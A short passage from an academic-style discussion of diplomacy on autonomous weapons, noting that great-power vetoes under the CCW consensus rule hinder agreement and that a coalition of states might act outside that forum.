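The great powers' unwillingness, one of the obstacles Long and Xu listed in 2020, remains, and the consensus rule still gives each of them a veto. Bode and colleagues (2023) concluded from the conduct of China, Russia and the United States that agreement would be hard to reach in any forum that requires consensus. They put more hope in a group of states taking the lead outside the CCW, as others had done for earlier weapons bans. Such a group could agree on a stricter definition than China's, but probably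 without the countries building most of the weapons.
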